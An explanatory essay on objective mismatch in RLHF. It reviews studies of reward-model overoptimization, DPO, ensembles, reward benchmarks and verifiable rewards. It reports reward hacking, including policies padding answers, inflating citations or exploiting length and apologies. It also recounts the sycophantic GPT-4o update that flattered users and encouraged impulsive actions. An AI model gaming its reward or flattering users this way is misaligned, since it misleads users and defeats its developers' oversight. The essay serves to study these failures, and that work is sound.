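Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt and therefore the same Z, which cancels in the difference between their scores. The reward model's loss depends only on that difference, so Rafailov and colleagues could put this expression into the ordinary loss and train the policy on it directly. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. Without the shared term, the implied scores are 0.069 and −0.069, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.626.

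Lambert and Calandra mention DPO only in passing, among new algorithms for training the policy. Of their three links, DPO removes the one between reward model and policy but leaves data selection and evaluation unsolved. The loss still maximizes the likelihood of recorded choices, so a policy trained on comparisons that favor hedging will learn to hedge. DPO also uses a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers that a different model wrote. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the starting model on the preferred answers, which reduces the difference between it and the model that wrote them.

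### The proposed remedies

Most of the remedies concern the reward model, and Lambert and Calandra say that solving the problem depends on understanding how well that model performs. Besides measuring accuracy, they want developers to test whether a reward model is consistent, resists text designed to fool it, and is well calibrated on different kinds of data. When a well-calibrated model gives one text an 80 percent chance of being preferred over another, it is right about 80 percent of the time. A consistent model gives similar scores to texts with the same meaning. Comparing a reward model's scores for "kill a process" and "stop a process" might have revealed a fault like the one suspected in Llama 2.

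Some of their suggestions for training come from robotics. Developers could train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, as PETS does with its dynamics models, or borrow PETS's probabilistic losses. They could also draw on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior, and replace PPO with algorithms designed for language. The reward model could also be used to steer the chatbot toward better answers as it writes.

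Data was a bottleneck for researchers outside the large companies. The open preference datasets came from sources such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, and nobody had shown that models trained on them could match the best ones. A company with many users can retrain its reward model on their feedback after each release, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT to reduce evasive and long-winded answers. This lets it correct a mismatch step by step but adds a second feedback loop, in which users' reactions to one model shape the reward for the next.

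To evaluate a chatbot, developers mostly reported how often people preferred it to a rival. They could choose prompts that suited their model, and often did not release the prompts. Lambert and Calandra ask for consistent tests that others can reproduce. They did not test any of these remedies, and say methods that merge the policy and the reward model into one network still need testing at the scale of the largest models.

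## What later evidence shows about the three links

Lambert and Calandra argued from examples, but researchers have now measured all three links. The best-known measurements cover the link between reward model and policy, and they predate *The Alignment Ceiling* by a year.

### Measuring overoptimization

Researchers can't tell where a reward model's score diverges from the real quality of answers without knowing that quality, and asking people to judge enough answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against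 each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: the language model writes n answers, and the proxy's top-scoring answer wins. A larger n means a harder search for whatever the proxy scores highly. It also moves the output further from what the language model would ordinarily write, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score follows the curve

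gold score = d(a − b·d)

where a sets how fast the score rises at first and b how strongly it bends down. A score of 0 is the average for the starting model. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
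| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing from six answers already brings three quarters of the possible gain. With 24 million, the answer with the highest proxy score is on average no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000, so the last row lies well outside the range they tested.

For PPO the curve is d(a − b·log d), with different constants. Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

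Noise in the proxy explains only part of the curve. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of any rise in the proxy score is noise, but the gold score still rises. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly.

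How far a policy can safely move depends on how much data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks overoptimization. More data raises the limit very slowly. Doubling the gain requires four times the log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. This comes closer to a real ceiling than anything in Lambert and Calandra's paper. However, it applies to comparisons collected in advance, and the proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, which is unrealistic. The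 formula still fitted the experiments closely, with an R² of 97 to 99 percent.

### Ensembles and DPO

When Lambert and Calandra discussed training several reward models as one remedy, experiments already supported it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined the models' scores by taking either the lowest one or an average with a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, they saw no overoptimization with either rule. In PPO, both rules reduced it, but it disappeared only when they added a small KL penalty. Comparing the models' scores cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share. According to the title of a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Lambert and Calandra cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

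DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but policies trained with it still overoptimize. Rafailov and a partly different team showed this for DPO and two similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those in the dataset, and the win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

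Lambert and Calandra could only sketch a plot of reward rising while evaluations fall, but such a plot now exists for real training runs. *R-Align* (2026) reports two training runs of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, each with a different reward model. Although the reward models had scored about equally well on three benchmarks and the reward climbed steadily in both runs, one policy kept improving while the other's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

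### When an accurate reward model trains a policy badly

In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, including Lambert, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In most domains, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time.

The team first tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling. Benchmark scores and results on seven other tests had a correlation of 0.87, so accuracy was an excellent guide. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The policy's average on nine tests was 54.1 before training, and they recorded the best checkpoint of each run. Four of the 17 show what happened:

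| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a different chat model | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the policy's starting model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same base, trained three times over the data at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same base, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns average different tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.) The most accurate reward model was the best of the 17 at picking answers but almost useless for training. The one that scored 49.8 trained the policy about as well as models that scored nearly 20 points higher. A very bad reward model did harm, but above a modest level, more accuracy didn't help. Training depended more on whether the reward model came from the same lineage as the policy and whether it had learned from the kind of prompts used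 in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. The algorithm makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the first answer is 0.4 above the average under one model and 0.01 above it under the other, so the second model's training signal is one-fortieth as strong. Multiplying all scores by a constant is not a reliable fix, because a reward model can give very different scores to answers the policy almost never writes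 and nearly equal scores to the ones it usually writes.

They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, that minimum is ten times longer. To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with five ordinary reward models and one built to rank every pair correctly but with small gaps between scores. The ordinary models ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but they raised the gold score much faster than the perfect ranker did. During the first couple of epochs, training on an ordinary reward model even worked better than training on the gold score itself.

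After one epoch, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative sign is weak evidence because there were so few reward models, one of them built to illustrate the point. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where the gold score levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may fall. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, only the top-ranked answer is used, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

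Their measurements also support Lambert and Calandra's complaint that developers test reward models on the wrong data. A reward model trained only on answers from other language models was 76 percent accurate on such answers but 59 percent accurate on the policy's own, a drop that an accuracy score from a standard benchmark would not have shown.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same Princeton group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they stopped counting errors that their theory identified as harmless. Some errors help. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre but more probable answer 0.8, and all others −1. Training on these true rewards stalled at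 the mediocre answer. When the team wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

A benchmark can predict training results if it fits the task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers trained a policy with 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results, while scores on their own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60 percent. Some of that advantage is expected, since the second benchmark was designed for the skill in question, but the result supports Lambert and Calandra's advice to match the reward to the chatbot's intended use.

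Reward models can also differ in ways that benchmarks miss. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also led to about 3 percent higher accuracy on a mathematics competition but made almost no difference to coding.

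### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Lambert and Calandra thought the link between policy and evaluation contributed least to the mismatch. A failure at OpenAI in 2025 suggests this link deserves more attention. On 25 April, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

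OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good before release. The small number of users who tried the new version of the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

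The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

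The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' preferences, so it shared a weakness with the new reward, since a policy that learns to please users will tend to pass a test of whether users are pleased. Lambert and Calandra may still be right about the main cause, because the trouble seems to have started in the reward, but the evaluations were the last chance to stop it. The case also shows a risk in the second feedback loop they described, in which a company trains on reactions to its own chatbot. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and treat behavior problems as grounds to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

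### What verifiable rewards change

In 2023, Lambert and Calandra noted that some researchers had begun to reward code for running correctly or passing unit tests, and called this an early solution to the problem of specifying a reward. Such verifiable rewards have since driven much of the progress in reasoning models. In mathematics and coding, a program that checks the answer can replace the learned reward model. If a problem has one known answer, training and evaluation can use the same check, which leaves little mismatch between them.

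But a check can also be an incomplete proxy. Shang and colleagues point out that rewards for mathematics usually don't depend on the intermediate steps and are sometimes based on a misreading of the final answer, and that unit tests never cover every case. A program can therefore pass every test and still return the wrong output for other inputs.

Even with a reliable check, developers have to decide how to score partial success. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When the model got half a point for each instruction and one was much easier than the other, it sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally hard, either scheme tended to work.

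*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) nearly repeats the gold-model experiment with exact checks. The researchers built an exact checker and seven degraded versions, each with a fault at one stage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each degraded version and scored every answer with the exact checker. Against one faulty checker, the policy learned to pad its answers and inflate their citations, as they had predicted. Its true reward ended below that of a policy trained with the exact checker in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference was significant in most repeats. Exploitation was even worse with a second lenient checker.

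Lambert's textbook calls overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. These results suggest that the problem can occur without a learned reward, since a policy can also exploit a fixed program with a gap in it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis, supports this and concludes that controlling the exploitation of a faulty checker requires information about correctness from outside the checker, such as audits of some answers. And for most chatbot requests, such as advice or help with a letter, no program can check whether the answer is good.

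### Is objective mismatch just Goodhart's law?

A skeptic could describe most of this evidence without mentioning objective mismatch. Gao and colleagues explain their curves by Goodhart's law. Lambert's textbook defines overoptimization as a case in which a training metric "ends up being mismatched from the final evaluations of interest", which is close to the definition of objective mismatch. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had already published a finer classification in 2018, dividing Goodhart's law into four types: noise in the measure, extreme cases where the measure no longer applies, correlation without causation, and deliberate manipulation. Research on overoptimization has also produced formulas that predict results, while Lambert and Calandra's three links give no numerical predictions.

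The main reply is that developers can use the links to decide where to look. Lambert and Calandra sort failures by which two parts of the system are mismatched, and so by which part to repair, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant sort them by why a measure misleads. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had to reconsider its reward signals and add a missing test. Saying that the measure became a target explains the first change but doesn't identify the missing test.

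Some failures involve no overoptimization. Razin and colleagues' perfect ranker always gave the better answer the higher score, so the policy had no error to exploit, but the policy still improved slowly. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, training with the most accurate reward model barely changed the policy's performance. The team recorded the best checkpoint of each run, so training for too long cannot explain this result unless performance peaked almost immediately. Both cases resemble the mismatch in robot control.

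This reply justifies a separate term, but not everything Lambert and Calandra include under it. The perfect ranker was slow but did not lead the policy in a wrong direction, so more computing power might have solved the problem. Because the term covers slow training, missing tests and exploited rewards, it is also of little use in explaining any one of them until somebody identifies which link failed.

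Neither vocabulary defines the true objective. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their gold model leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. Lambert and Calandra concede that the mismatches in RLHF may exist because human preferences have no formal objective. OpenAI described a practical version of this difficulty in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".
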